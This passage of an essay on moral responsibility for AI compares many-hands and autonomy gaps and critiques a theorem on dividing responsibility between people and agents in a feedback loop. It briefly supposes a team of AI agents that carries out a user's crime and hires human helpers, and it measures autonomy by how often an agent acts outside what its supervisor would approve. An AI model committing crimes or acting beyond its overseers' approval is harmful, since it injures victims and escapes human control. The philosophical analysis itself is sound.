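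To decide who counts as a cause, they suggest a legal test called NESS, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose forty bags of weedkiller are just enough to poison the village well. Any forty bags then form a sufficient set, and each bag in that set is necessary to it. Every household is therefore a cause, although no single household made a difference. The diagram would show fifty causes and fifty people who lacked the knowledge or control to be blamed, which would be informative. A diagram of Marta's accident would show only one person and one cart, with no other contributors to sort out.

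They also propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The role of the Herald's chief officer failed the last criterion, because he had to be at the doors and on the bridge at the same time. These criteria are good for closing a many-hands gap in advance, but they would not have helped Marta foresee the swerve.

Krook treats many hands as another description of the loss of control, and he extends the idea to groups of AI agents and to the instructions one agent receives from its developer, its user and its tools. His three scenarios show why this can mislead. One, the source of the errands example, may leave a real gap. In another, the user is anonymous, so there may be a culprit whom nobody can find. In the third, a user orders a team of agents to commit a crime and the agents hire people to help. The user is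 to blame for that crime, however many agents and helpers were involved.

Krook says that the scenarios raise a responsibility gap. His remedies include strict liability for users and the people whom agents hire, where the risk is common knowledge. That may be reasonable for a user who profits from the agent, but it would be much harsher on someone who accepted a small fee to photograph a door and whose excuse is that she saw only a small part of the plan.

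*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes a single gap to systems without operators, manufacturers nobody can identify and scattered collectives of programmers. It warns, citing Helen Nissenbaum, that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. It also asks what happens if a system that people have come to trust for settling disputes outlives its owner. That question is mostly about forward-looking responsibility, since somebody must maintain the system or switch it off. Knowing who wrote the code or making the program more predictable would not give anyone that job.

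Merging the problems can also distort blame, in a way that depends on which one is treated as the other. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the human decisions about its training, permissions and release. This happens when people describe a many-hands problem as an autonomy problem, as in some confusions about the race between developers. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* guards against that mistake by treating ethical failures of AI as failures of governance, rooted in human choices, even where opacity complicates matters. But applying that approach to every harm would imply that somebody failed when the cart swerved, and Marta would be the only candidate.

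### A theorem about people and agents in a loop

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that no fair division of responsibility is possible for some combinations of people and AI agents. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, which may go to people or machines, and set four rules for the division.

- Only those who contributed causally to the outcome may have a share.
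- Nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they knew and did.
- At least one share must be above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into trifles.
- The shares must add up to 100 per cent.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They then consider a loop in which people and agents respond to one another's actions, and let *a* be the autonomy of its least autonomous agent. They argue that there will be outcomes that only members of the loop affect, and that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.

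With *n* members, the shares can total at most *n*(1 − *a*), but the rules require a total of 1. This is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 in a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 30 per cent, leaving at least 10 per cent that no member can bear. Audits don't help unless they make the agents less autonomous.

In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a doctor, a diagnostic program and a treatment program form a loop in a hospital. The programs' scores are 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so *a* is 0.175 and responsibility can be fully divided, partly because the programs may hold shares. The doctor can bear at most 82.5 per cent, so at least 17.5 per cent must go to software. If only people can be responsible, as most writers think, there is a shortfall even in this case, which they class as unproblematic.

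The proof assumes that each agent acts, at least approximately, partly as a person would want and partly on its own policy, although a weaker condition may be enough. It also assumes that the network does not change during the period studied. Feedback must also die away, which excludes markets where selling leads to more selling, as it may have done in 2010. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency.

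The rule about prediction is the most doubtful part. If a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on his way home, and he does kill someone, the rule limits his share of responsibility to 0.1 per cent, and there may be nobody to take the rest. The rule limits responsibility by how well a person can predict that something will happen, but the knowledge condition requires only knowing that it might. The cap of 1 − *a* is also questionable. If the pharmacy's program learned from its staff's corrections, the program and the staff would form a loop, and nobody could predict any single error. But however independent the program was, the director could still be almost certain that there would be some errors this year.

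The drunk driver case also casts doubt on their claim that systems without loops always allow a full division. Their argument assumes that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 100 per cent, which is false when the outcome surprises everyone. An outcome that surprises everyone is therefore enough to break the rules, even in a system without a loop.

As stated, though, the theorem requires both high autonomy and a loop containing at least one person and one machine. It does not require many contributors, and having many helps. The figures below assume that *a* is 0.8.

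| Members of the loop | Most that each can bear | Most that all can bear together | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | None |
| 10 | 20% | 200% | None |

The shortfall is largest when one person has one machine. That is Marta's situation with her cart, or close to it, and far from the village's. Merging all the people in a loop into one would increase the shortfall, and making the agents predictable would remove it. Judged by the two questions, the theorem therefore describes an autonomy gap.

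Tibebu and Shemtaga also give a case of pure dispersion to show that their rules are independent of one another. A hundred agents can each predict an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent, and each takes a 1 per cent share. The shares add up to 100 per cent, but none is large enough to matter. The example does not require a loop or depend on whether the agents are machines. The two gaps therefore break different rules. With the autonomous machine, the shares cannot add up to 100 per cent, while with the hundred contributors they do, but every share is trivial.
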